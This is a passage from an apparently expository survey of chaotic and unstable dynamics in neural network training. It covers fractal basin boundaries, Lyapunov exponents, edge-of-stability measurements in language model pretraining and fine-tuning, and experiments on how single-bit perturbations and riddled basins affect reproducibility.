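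The penalty also limits a run that converges to a minimum to two possible end points, the minimum nearest its start and the one farthest away. Near parts of the boundary, a tiny change can switch the run from one to the other. This unpredictability disappears at smaller learning rates. Liang and Montúfar give a bound on the learning rate below which almost every run converges, and they prove that below half that bound almost every run reaches the nearest minimum. The one-weight example behaves the same way without a penalty. From a start of 2.2, the weight never changes sign if the learning rate is below 0.26, half the critical value.

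*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022) describes a similar fractal boundary for another simple loss function. Runs that start near the boundary usually oscillate chaotically at first, then settle into a regular two-step oscillation and converge.

### Other routes to chaos

The learning rate in the one-weight example has to exceed the stability threshold of the whole valley before chaos sets in. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied a loss that needs much less, because it has fine ripples on top of its large-scale shape. One of their examples adds ripples to the same double valley, tilted slightly:

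f(x) = (x² − 1)²/4 + x/8 + ε(sin(x/ε) + sin(√2x/ε)), with ε = 0.01

The ripples change the loss by at most 0.02, but their curvature can reach 3/ε = 300. A learning rate of 0.1 is far below the valley's threshold of about 1 but far above the sharpest ripples' threshold of 2/300, or about 0.0067. The weight therefore drifts toward the bottom of the valley but keeps jumping irregularly over the ripples.

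Kong and Tao proved that gradient descent on such one-weight losses is chaotic at any fixed learning rate η below some limit, provided the ripples are fine enough. They also found that, for a valley with a single minimum and a random version of the update, the weight's long-run distribution is approximately proportional to exp(−2f₀(x)/(ησ²)), where f₀ is the loss without ripples and σ² is the variance of the ripples' gradient. Deterministic gradient descent approaches the same distribution under further assumptions, which they support mainly with numerical experiments. They suggest that noise in the training data could create ripples in a network's loss.

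Their definition of chaos is also weaker than requiring a positive Lyapunov exponent for typical runs. It requires cycles of every length, and these can exist even when runs from almost every starting point settle into one stable cycle. The narrow periodic ranges in the one-weight example show that both can happen at once.

An adaptive optimizer can be chaotic even on a quadratic loss. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) studies RMSProp, essentially Adam without momentum, on such losses. The minimum loses stability when the learning rate exceeds 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest curvature and ε here is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is 10⁻⁸ and λ is 1, this threshold is only 2 × 10⁻⁸.

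Crossing this threshold does not make training diverge, because larger gradients shorten later steps, as in Adam. Loh and colleagues prove that every run eventually stays near the minimum, within a distance proportional to the learning rate. They also prove that two-step cycles exist in that region. In numerical experiments with two to five weights, they found chaotic motion at some settings. They followed some of the non-chaotic oscillations into a simplified version of Adam, but this does not show that Adam can be chaotic.

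Whether oscillations at the edge of stability become chaotic depends on the shape of the loss as well as the learning rate. Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2023), in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, analyzed a two-layer linear network trained on one example. As they raised the learning rate, its oscillations went through period-doubling and became chaotic. By contrast, *Trajectory Alignment* (2023) identifies losses for which the period never doubles beyond a two-step cycle. In its simplified one-variable dynamics with the log-cosh loss, whose gradient is bounded, that cycle remains stable however far the system is past the stability threshold.

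### Measured exponents in small networks

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa measured Lyapunov exponents in an 83-weight network that classifies iris flowers into three species from four measurements (*Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, 2024). They used full-batch gradient descent, so training had no randomness after initialization, and they trained copies of the network with each initial weight changed by at most 10⁻⁸.

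At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell steadily and the copies drifted apart, but not exponentially. At a learning rate of 1, the distance between copies grew exponentially near the start of training, with an average exponent of about 0.33, so it doubled roughly every two steps. The average excludes about 10% of the 500 starting points, because the team kept only those with a good exponential fit and an exponent above 0.05. Late in training, the distance often oscillated with a short period, which suggests the runs had settled into regular cycles. At a learning rate of 5, many runs switched between nearly periodic and irregular behavior, and the network learned little.

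*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025) applied the method to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The main network had one hidden layer of 64 units and about 51,000 weights. Exponents turned positive as the learning rate rose from 1 to 10. At a rate of 10, the distance roughly doubled at every step for about 30 steps and then leveled off. The average exponent in the illustrated case was about 0.68.

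Training took the fewest steps to reach 90% accuracy on test images at a learning rate of about 7.5, where almost every starting point showed exponential growth. By this measure, sensitivity to the starting point did not prevent learning. The same pattern appeared with other activation functions, a deeper network, a convolutional network and the CIFAR-10 images. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026), a later study of training trajectories, also reports it. The growth lasted only for the first few dozen steps, and the sharpness later settled near 2/η.

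That order of events makes it doubtful that oscillation at the edge of stability caused the early growth. Negative curvature is another possible cause. A difference between two runs along a direction of curvature κ is multiplied by 1 − ηκ at each step, so it grows if κ is above 2/η, and also if κ is negative, however small the learning rate η is. Two runs separate this way near x = 0 in the one-weight example, where the curvature is −1.

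Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf (2022), in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, tested which kind of curvature caused the local growth. They used mini-batches to train small networks on images of digits and clothing, and computed the Hessian at every step. For most of training, almost no eigenvalue exceeded 2/η, so the growth came almost entirely from negative curvature. Removing the directions of negative curvature from each update badly impaired learning, while removing those of positive curvature had only a small effect.

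The exponents in these experiments were positive at first and then fell toward zero. Copies that started 0.1 apart kept separating slowly after accuracy leveled off. Herrmann and colleagues described the distance between them as √(αt² + βt), a combination of steady drift and a random walk. The distance grew exponentially only early on, so the evidence again points to a temporary chaotic phase.

### Exponents late in training

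In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) measured exponents after a long period of training. The model was a very small, one-block transformer that learned to predict sequences of 12 symbols under full-batch gradient descent. Farid tried 56 learning rates from 0.02 to 4 with each of three seeds, and 48 trained successfully for each seed. Below 0.05, the loss rose and fell on alternate steps around its downward trend. At higher rates, the oscillations became larger and less regular. The 400 steps recorded for each run were too few to show whether this happened through period-doubling.

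In 26 runs, Farid followed several small differences between trajectories for another 400 steps, rescaling them at every step to keep them small. This avoids the leveling-off that limits the measurements on iris flowers and MNIST. The largest difference changed by a factor of 0.9998 to 1.019 every two steps, depending on the run. The highest factor corresponds to an exponent of about 0.009 per step, or a doubling every 74 steps. Farid calls the dynamics "neutral or weakly chaotic".

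Between two and six eigenvalues were above 2/η at any one time. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) explains why oscillations persist when several eigenvalues are at the edge together, but persistent oscillations can still be regular. Farid's exponents are more direct evidence, and the highest is less than a thirtieth of the average Danovski and colleagues measured early in training.

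The boundary between learning rates where training succeeded and those where it diverged was also irregular. With one seed, training diverged at a learning rate of 1.68 but succeeded at some higher rates, up to 2.47. This pattern is consistent with a fractal boundary, but a grid of 56 learning rates is too coarse to show that the boundary is fractal.

### How far the proofs carry over

Both minima in the one-weight example have a curvature of 2, so there is no flatter minimum to move to, and at a learning rate of 1.3 the curvature stays 30% above the threshold. Hofmann finds a similar margin, about 33%, in the limit of a very deep chain of linear layers. A network with many weights can instead lower its sharpness through self-stabilization, which tends to keep the sharpness near the threshold. When Hofmann splits the single weight into two factors, the oscillations already push them toward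 flatter minima. In Farid's transformer, the sharpness was 5% to 14% above 2/η. That is less than the one-weight example needs for chaos, although a margin for one direction may not apply when several are unstable at once.

Liang and Montúfar's results concern learning rates close to the largest at which training converges, but the edge of stability first appears at lower ones. They observed both regimes when they trained a three-layer network on two classes of CIFAR-10 images. With plain gradient descent, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η at smaller learning rates, but at larger ones a slight change in the learning rate could move it to almost any value below 2/η. When they varied the starting weights instead, they found fractal patterns in the final loss and sharpness. A sharpness near 2/η therefore does not by itself indicate this kind of unpredictability.

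Their proofs extend to larger matrices only for certain starting weights, such as multiples of the identity matrix. For networks with polynomial activation functions, they prove that the update map has the folding structure their argument requires. The argument also requires the folding to occur at a boundary between basins, which they do not prove.

The measured exponents have a different weakness. Each covers a limited number of steps, and exponential growth can be temporary, as it was for the two weights that started on either side of zero. Leveling-off does not rule out chaos, because the distance between two chaotic runs also levels off once it is as large as the region they move in. The choice of starting weights may also have contributed to the early growth, though how much is unknown. In the main MNIST experiment, Jiménez-González and colleagues drew them with a standard deviation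 of 1, whereas a common default for a layer with 784 inputs keeps every weight within 1/28 of zero.

Temporary growth is still enough to make rounding errors visible. At an exponent of 0.68, a difference grows by a factor of 100 million in about 27 steps. Two runs with the same seed could separate during such a phase even if the rest of training were stable. The exponent measures how fast they separate, but it does not determine whether the finished networks behave differently.

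## Are language models trained in an unstable regime?

Most of the experiments described so far used small networks, and many used the whole training set at every step. Developers train language models on mini-batches, usually with AdamW, and change the learning rate during training. Measurements from 2026 show that pretraining under these conditions often runs very close to the stability threshold. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for post-training.

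### A stability test for pretraining

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pretraining runs. The runs used AdamW to train models with 43 million to 787 million weights. In most runs the learning rate rose during the first 4% of steps, stayed constant, and then fell during the last 20%.

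The idea behind the test is to stop the curvature from changing. Self-stabilization lets a real run survive above its threshold, but a run on a fixed quadratic explodes there. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a checkpoint and replace the loss on each mini-batch B with a quadratic that has the same gradient g and Hessian H at that point. Hold Adam's scaling matrix P fixed as well.
2. Estimate the most negative curvature at the checkpoint, and add enough positive curvature, c, in every direction to cancel it.
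3. Simulate 25 or 50 steps of training from the checkpoint. Once the weights have moved by ε, the gradient is g + Hε + cPε.
4. Repeat the simulation at a range of learning rates, for example from 0.6 to 1.4 times the real one, using the same mini-batches each time.
5. Find the lowest rate at which the weights move further than a very large cutoff (100,000, in units scaled by P). This is the estimated critical learning rate.

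Cai and colleagues count a checkpoint as being at the edge of stability if its critical rate is within 10% of the real one. In one of their examples, the simulated loss stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real rate but diverged at 1.2 times.

For the largest model, the Hessian would have about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries, far too many to store. The simulation needs only the product Hε, which takes about three times as much computation as a gradient.

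Step 2 is necessary because optimization diverges at every learning rate on a quadratic with any negative curvature. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining. After the initial warm-up, it was usually less than a tenth as large as the strongest positive curvature, a condition they call the edge of convexity.

Measuring the most negative curvature on a single mini-batch would exaggerate it. Suppose one batch has curvatures of −5 and 5 along two directions, and another has 5 and −5. Each batch has a minimum of −5, but the curvatures average to zero in both directions. The estimate therefore used a fresh mini-batch at every step, so that such differences would tend to cancel.

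### Why mini-batches move the threshold

With full-batch gradient descent, the critical learning rate is 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the loss. Mini-batches change this threshold because each one has its own curvature.

Suppose the average curvature along some direction is 150, but half of the mini-batches have a curvature of 50 and the other half 250. At a learning rate of 0.01, a full-batch step multiplies the error by −0.5, which shrinks it. A mini-batch step multiplies the error by either 0.5 or −1.5. The squares of these two factors average (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, so the average squared error grows by 25% per step.

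In general, if the curvature varies between batches with variance v, the average squared error stays bounded only when

(1 − ηλ)² + η²v < 1, or equivalently η < 2λ/(λ² + v)

In the example, v is 10,000, and the critical rate falls from 0.0133 to 0.0092. Batches also differ in their gradients, which keeps the weights jittering but does not move the threshold. A real network has many interacting directions and momentum, so the critical rate no longer follows from the sharpness alone. Cai and colleagues define the critical rate through the average squared error, but their simulation follows only one sequence of batches at each learning rate, so their estimate is less exact than the definition.

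### Pretraining often sits at the edge

The team trained the three larger model sizes at eight peak learning rates each and tested ten checkpoints per run while the rate was constant. At the three lowest peak rates, from about 0.0003 to 0.00125, 54 of the 90 checkpoints were at the edge, and many of the others were close to it. For the 787-million-weight model, the critical rate was between 0.9 and 1.2 times the actual learning rate at 29 of 30 checkpoints.

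Higher peak rates pushed training past the edge. At a peak of 0.04, the critical rate averaged only about a tenth of the rate in use, and the models finished with a higher loss. But being somewhat past the edge did not necessarily harm training. The best peak rate for the largest model was 0.0025. Across that rate and the four higher ones, the critical rate was more than 10% below the rate in use at 44 of 50 checkpoints, so at least four of the ten checkpoints at the best rate were past the edge.

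Batch size also affected how long the model stayed near the edge. With batches of 512 or 1,024 text sequences, the 43-million-weight model stayed there for most of training. With batches of 256, it was near the edge only at the start, and from step 3,600 onward the simulation did not explode at any learning rate tested.

This is compatible with the example above, in which variation between batches lowered the threshold, because that example held the average curvature fixed. In real training, the curvature depends on the batch size and the learning rate, and smaller batches tend to steer training toward flatter regions. The team also reduced the learning rate by a factor of 1.4 whenever they halved the batch, which by itself moves a run away from the edge.

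The batch size at which the edge appeared varied across five text datasets and correlated strongly (0.95) with the largest batch size that kept the final loss within 0.3% of the best. The edge appeared below this limit on two datasets and above it on three, so developers who choose the largest batch size that does not hurt the loss could end up on either side of the edge.

Lowering the learning rate raises the threshold, and the curvature may or may not catch up. Cai and colleagues tested this by cutting the rate abruptly partway through training:

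| Peak learning rate | Rate after the cut | Checkpoints at the edge afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 70% of peak | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 70% of peak | 7 |
| 0.0005 | 70% of peak | none |
| 0.002 | 60% of peak | none |
| 0.002 | 45% of peak | none |
| 0.002 | 30% of peak | none |

After the cut to 60%, the median critical rate was 1.3 times the new rate. After the cut to 30%, the simulation for 35 of 41 checkpoints stayed bounded at every learning rate tested. Gradual decay had a similar effect, and the negative curvature also weakened.

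The test has a built-in error that can be nearly as large as the margin used to classify a checkpoint. When negative curvature is at its 10% limit, the correction in step 2 raises the largest curvature by a tenth, which lowers the threshold by about 9% before accounting for noise.

The team also used a vocabulary of only 8,192 tokens and removed any text with rare tokens from the test data. Adam's average squared gradient is tiny for a token the model seldom sees, which can greatly inflate the preconditioned curvature. Models with larger vocabularies have more such tokens, and how these affect the stability of real runs is still an open question. The experiments on language models used only AdamW, so they do not show what happens with Muon.

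### Sharpness in a model with 7 billion weights

A measure that takes less compute makes it possible to study larger models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) take the optimizer's latest update direction d and try steps of different lengths along it. They define the critical learning rate η_c as the smallest η at which the step raises the loss, so that L(w − ηd) exceeds L(w), and the critical sharpness as 2/η_c.

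To find η_c, they double or halve the learning rate until one value lowers the loss and another raises it, and then repeatedly halve the interval between the two. This usually takes five or six forward passes, in which the model computes its loss but no gradients. Standard methods for finding the largest eigenvalue can need hundreds of iterations, and they require second derivatives, which much of the software that speeds up language model training does not support.

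On a quadratic loss with plain gradient descent, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the curvatures:

Σcᵢ²λᵢ / Σcᵢ²

where cᵢ is the part of the gradient that lies along the i-th eigenvector. If the curvatures are 20 and 1 and the gradient has equal parts along both directions, the result is 10.5, about half the true sharpness. The two measures agree only when the gradient points along the sharpest direction.

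In small GPT-style models trained with AdamW, Kalra and colleagues compared critical sharpness with the preconditioned sharpness. The latter fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at its threshold while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but hovered somewhat below the threshold. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, lowers Adam's threshold to

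(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of the decay. At a learning rate of 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this replaces 2,000 with 1,999.9 in the first bracket, so the effect is negligible.

They then measured the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. Its pretraining covered 4 trillion tokens, with the learning rate declining toward a tenth of its peak. Mid-training added 50 billion tokens of selected material, and the rate fell to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start of pretraining, then rose through the rest of pretraining and mid-training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also describes an early move from sharp to flatter regions, with spikes and plateaus in the loss when training is near the stability boundary.

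The later rise is expected if sharpness follows a threshold that rises as the learning rate falls. But sharpness can also rise while well below the threshold, so the OLMo-2 result is weaker evidence for the edge of stability than the simulations by Cai and colleagues. At the end of mid-training the threshold grows without limit, and sharpness cannot follow it.

There is also evidence from an intervention. *Taming Curvature* (2026) describes limiting the curvature of large Transformers by gradually increasing their effective depth during training. This widened the range of stable learning rates and reduced loss spikes.

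### What this suggests about post-training

Post-training usually runs at much lower learning rates, which often decay. When Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 7B on a mix of math and pretraining data, a rate of 0.00003 gave the best balance between new and old skills. That is about one-fortieth of the 0.00125 at which Cai and colleagues often found the edge. With β₁ = 0.9 and no mini-batch noise, Adam's threshold would be about 1.3 million at the lower rate, compared with about 30,000 at the higher one. The two rates come from different models, so the comparison is rough.

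No published study appears to have tracked how far a language model is from the stability threshold throughout supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, LoRA (a common way to train a small adapter) or reinforcement learning. Existing measurements cover only parts of the question.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) computed the loss at points along the straight line of each of the first 100 updates in supervised fine-tuning of a model with 1 billion weights. The updates were more likely to overshoot the lowest point on that line when fine-tuning started from a later pretraining checkpoint. This does not show that fine-tuning was unstable, because on a quadratic with curvature λ, overshooting begins at a learning rate of 1/λ, half the stability threshold.

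Kalra and colleagues measured curvature just before fine-tuning. They computed an update from the fine-tuning data and checked how far the model could move along it before its loss on other data rose. When the data mix was mostly math, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along that update as the losses on the other tasks. A step that suited the new task could therefore still damage what the model had learned before. They did not track this curvature during fine-tuning.

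In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured the largest curvature of individual LoRA adapter matrices before training began. One variant of LoRA started with about ten times the curvature of the standard version and needed a learning rate about ten times lower. With standard LoRA, a model with 1 billion weights answered about 20% of math problems correctly at its best learning rate, but fewer than 2% at a rate 3 to 10 times higher, depending on the batch size. Developers who tune LoRA for accuracy may therefore work fairly close to the point where training fails, although that point is not necessarily the edge of stability.

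There is even less evidence on preference optimization. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) measured the curvature of models trained with DPO and two related methods, but only for the weights of the final layer. Without comparing the curvature to the learning rate, we can't tell how close training was to the edge of stability.

Reinforcement learning can also become unstable because the model produces its own training data. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) found that sampling an improbable token can make the gradient spike, whereas gradients in supervised fine-tuning are steadier. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), training with GRPO, a common algorithm, collapsed with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. A method that used curvature estimates to control the updates kept learning under the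 same conditions. Curvature seems to matter here too, but a collapse under these settings is not evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning runs at the edge of stability.

The pretraining results give some reason to expect that fine-tuning at a low learning rate stays below the edge. In the experiments with abrupt cuts, reducing the learning rate to 60% of its peak of 0.002 was enough to leave the edge. Fine-tuning batches are also often small. The LoRA experiments on math used batches of 16 to 128 examples, while the small pretraining model left the edge at 256 sequences, although that limit may not carry over to other data and models.

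Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers and a wide range of learning rates. At low rates, all the optimizers followed nearly the same smooth path after correcting for overall step size. Training reached the edge of stability only at high rates. None of these optimizers rescaled the step for each weight the way Adam does, so the result supports the expectation for language models only indirectly.

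However, fine-tuning starts from a sharper model. Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights of five language models at different points in pretraining and measured how much their predictions changed, as a proxy for sharpness. In two of the models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, this sensitivity was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply as the rate decayed. Fine-tuning from a sharper checkpoint had much the same effect as using a higher learning rate. If pretraining ends with a learning rate near zero, fine-tuning also begins by raising it.

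*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that sharpness carries over. In models with 60 million weights, decaying the learning rate over only the last 5% of pretraining steps led to less forgetting after fine-tuning than longer decays did, even though a decay over 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss.

Full fine-tuning at a low learning rate probably stays below the edge of stability for most of the run, but it may come closer at the start, when the rate is highest. The evidence is too weak for even a tentative answer about LoRA at its best learning rate or about reinforcement learning.

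### The edge of stability is not chaos

Whether training is chaotic depends on whether two nearby runs keep separating on the real loss, and none of these measurements tests that. Cai and colleagues simulate training on a quadratic, where gradient descent cannot be chaotic, and critical sharpness describes only a single step.

Training can be past the edge of stability without being chaotic. In the earlier one-weight example with a learning rate of 1.1, the weight oscillated forever, but nearby runs approached each other.

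In the mini-batch example with curvatures of 50 and 250, suppose two runs start slightly apart and see the same batches in the same order. Each step multiplies the distance between them by 0.5 or 1.5, equally often in the long run. The distance therefore typically shrinks to 0.75 times its size every two steps, and the Lyapunov exponent is ½ ln 0.75, or about −0.14. The average squared distance still grows, because rare sequences with many high-curvature batches dominate the average. By Cai and colleagues' definition, this learning rate is above the critical one, but two runs that share a seed would normally end up together.

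A run that has left the edge of stability may still amplify rounding errors, because negative curvature pushes nearby runs apart at any learning rate, and Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pretraining. To find out, researchers would have to measure Lyapunov exponents while a language model trains, as Farid did for a very small transformer. The studies of critical learning rates and critical sharpness did not measure them.

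## How different are two runs that start almost the same?

Researchers have trained pairs of networks that start identical except for one small change, then compared them at the end of training to see how much the change mattered.

### Changing a single bit

In their 2021 paper *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 twice with all randomness fixed. Before the second run, they moved one weight to the next value that a 32-bit number can hold, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three of the 500 passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%.

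The two finished networks had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of variation and counted how often two of them disagreed:

| What differed between runs | Test images on which two networks disagreed |
|---|---|
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% |
| Rounding on the GPU | 10.5% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| All initial weights | 10.7% |
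| All sources of randomness together | 10.7% |

Training amplifies any difference between two runs to about the same level, so the effects of separate sources of variation don't add together, and fixing the seed helps little if rounding still varies. A small language model behaved the same way, with 17.7% disagreement between runs after a one-bit change and 17.4% with all sources of randomness switched on. On the easier MNIST digits, however, a one-bit change had only about half the effect of the other sources.

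Jordan repeated the experiment with one weight multiplied by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the changed and unchanged networks gave different predictions for 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. The gap was wider in short training runs, at 7.0% to 7.5% for the changed weight and about 8.5% for different seeds, which suggests that the effect of a small change takes time to grow.

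A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, was not sensitive in this way. Its loss has a single valley, and Summers and Dinneen found that the changed run stayed close to the original throughout training and made identical predictions. Adding just one hidden layer made the results vary.

### Perturbing a copy partway through training

Kwok and colleagues extended the experiment to changes of different sizes at different times. Their procedure has four steps:

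1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Copy it and add a small perturbation to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks to the end with the same mini-batches, the same random alterations of the images and deterministic arithmetic.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Without a perturbation, both networks ended with exactly the same weights, so any difference came from step 2. Kwok and colleagues measured the size of each perturbation relative to the network's random initial weights. Some perturbations pointed in random directions, and others followed the gradient of one extra mini-batch.

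They mainly compared the two networks by their loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between their weights. In the earlier example with the loss (w² − 1)²/4, the loss is 0 at both minima and 0.25 halfway between them, so the barrier is 0.25. Two networks in the same bowl-shaped valley have no barrier between them.

The main experiment used a ResNet-20 image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% produced a large barrier, and so did a change to a single weight that was smaller than the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same perturbations had much less effect after 125 steps, or 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a perturbation of about 10% produced a barrier. The learning rate was still rising at step 125, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the early gain in stability.

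Barriers can also arise between networks that compute the same function. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with all their connections, the weights change but the outputs stay the same. To test for this, Kwok and colleagues reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible, and the barriers remained. Pairs with higher barriers also differed more in how their later layers processed the same images. A better matching method might lower the barriers, but the networks had probably learned different functions.

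Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found a similar early window using a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. They call this early phase chaotic because of its sensitivity to perturbations. In a VGG-16 image network, perturbations before about step 2,500 led to barriers and different predictions, while later ones had far less effect. In a ResNet-20, the change came between roughly steps 100 and 500.

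Summers and Dinneen had found no such window. They trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting the randomness differ, and the final accuracies still varied almost as much. The results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen introduced new differences at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The measures also differ, and two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual inputs.

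Kwok and colleagues found that training was less sensitive when they raised the learning rate over the first 20% of training instead of the first 2%, and when they used a wider network with fewer layers. Combining the two reduced sensitivity further, but perturbations at the very start still produced barriers. Training with Adam was more sensitive than training with plain mini-batch gradient descent. Their results on batch size and weight decay are unclear because they draw opposite conclusions in the main text and the appendix.

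### Pretrained models

Pretrained networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a larger image network on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of up to 1% near the start of fine-tuning left no measurable barrier.

The two networks' weights still moved apart, ending at a distance of about 39.4 for perturbations of 0.001% and 0.1%, and 40.4 for a perturbation of 1%. Fine-tuning therefore amplified even the smallest change, but both networks stayed in the same valley.

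More pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the final checkpoint led to the highest barriers. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B on math problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and later checkpoints again led to higher barriers. Each result averages only two runs, but the results fit Rofin and colleagues' finding that some models' predictions become more sensitive to noise in the weights late in pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning runs can also differ in data order, which these experiments held fixed.

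Language models can be sensitive to small changes well after pretraining begins. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes a checkpoint at which a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ barely affected the loss on held-out text, but after 200 more steps, the model's most probable next token had changed in 35.7% of cases and its answers had changed on 16.2% of benchmark questions. This sensitivity was concentrated in certain windows of training, and the effect lasted for at least 2,000 steps.

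Rounding can remove most of the resemblance between two models over a full pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared same-seed runs of a model with 1 billion weights and found differences from the first step. At the end of pretraining, the cosine similarity between the weights of the original and a rerun was 0.110, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It was 0.0004 for two models with different seeds.

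### The distance did not grow exponentially

Kwok and colleagues found that the distance curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost indistinguishable, and that the distance did not grow exponentially over training. With a constant Lyapunov exponent throughout training, the distance would grow exponentially, and a starting difference 1,000 times larger would produce a final distance 1,000 times larger.

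This counts against the simple explanation that training is chaotic from start to finish and steadily multiplies small differences, but it does not rule out a short burst of exponential growth. A burst as short as the one Jiménez-González and colleagues measured on MNIST could be hard to see in a plot of 25,000 steps, and once the distance between the runs levels off, that distance no longer depends much on the size of the original change. Kwok and colleagues leave open what causes the runs to separate.

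### Riddled basins

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose an explanation based on where runs end rather than how fast they separate. An ordinary basin of attraction has an interior, so a small change to a starting point far enough from the boundary does not affect where training ends. A riddled basin has no interior, and some positive share of any region around a starting point, however small, leads to a different end point.

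Ly and Gong first studied a network with two hidden neurons and four weights:

f(x) = ½[v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)]

They trained it on eight random data points with full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 2.7. Riddling arises as follows:

1. If both neurons start with the same weights, they receive the same gradients and remain identical. The states with identical neurons form a plane that training can't leave. A second such plane contains the states in which the neurons' weights are exact opposites.
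2. Within the first plane, training is chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.119.
3. Training pulls nearby runs toward this plane on average. The exponents for directions leading away from it are negative, −0.019 and −0.181.
4. The pull is weak enough to fail for a while. The larger of these two exponents was positive over 28.9% of 32-step stretches and 0.7% of 512-step stretches. A run pushed away at such a moment can end on the second plane or diverge.
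5. The chaotic motion keeps returning close to the places where runs can escape. As a result, starting points that lead elsewhere occur throughout the basin.

The definition of a riddled basin does not say how large the share of these starting points is. To measure it, Ly and Gong trained pairs of networks whose initial weights differed by at most ε and recorded the fraction f(ε) that ended in different places. For small ε this fraction follows

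f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is called the uncertainty exponent. To halve the fraction, one has to make ε smaller by a factor of 2^(1/φ):

| Type of boundary | φ | Gain in precision needed to halve the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 2 times |
| Fractal, in Liang and Montúfar's example | 0.751 | 2.5 times |
| Riddled, in the four-weight network | 0.080 | about 5,800 times |

Going from 7 significant digits to 16 makes numbers a billion times more precise, but at an exponent of 0.08, this reduces the uncertain fraction only by a factor of about five.

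The evidence for riddling in this small network is strong but not a complete proof. Ly and Gong proved that training can't leave the planes. They computed the Lyapunov exponents numerically and inferred the unstable points on the plane from fluctuations in those exponents. If these conditions hold, established theory implies that the basin is riddled. Their maps of end points also showed finer and finer structure as they zoomed in. Riddling depended on the learning rate. The same network showed none at a rate of 0.1 and a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at a rate of 1.

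### Similar patterns in deep networks

To look for riddling in a deeper network, Ly and Gong trained a 12-layer VGG network with 12,036 weights on MNIST after mislabeling half of the training images. They fixed the order of the mini-batches and repeated the measurements on an ordinary processor with deterministic arithmetic. Some neurons in the last hidden layer shrank to zero during training, and they identified each end point by which neurons had done so. A grid of about 65,000 starting points led to 1,772 different end points.

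Nearby starting points led to different end points almost half the time. Making the initial difference ten billion times smaller did not lower this rate (the uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002). Even when the starting weights differed by single bits, 47.7% of pairs ended differently.

The networks' answers differed much less than their end points. Churn, the share of inputs on which two networks disagree, leveled off at about 2.9%, and it also hardly depended on the size of the initial difference.

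Ly and Gong also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then started pairs of runs close to the resulting weights. Churn averaged 27% at a nearly optimal learning rate, again regardless of the initial difference. Because there are only two possible answers, two models disagree only when exactly one is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore have been at least 13.5%, so some of the churn may come from runs that trained poorly.

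These results are consistent with riddled basins but do not establish them. Ly and Gong analyzed the stability of the end points in the small network but could not do so in a large one, and for many architectures researchers do not know all the planes that training can't leave. They also recorded the state of the VGG networks after 30 passes through the data and expect the map of end points to change with further training.

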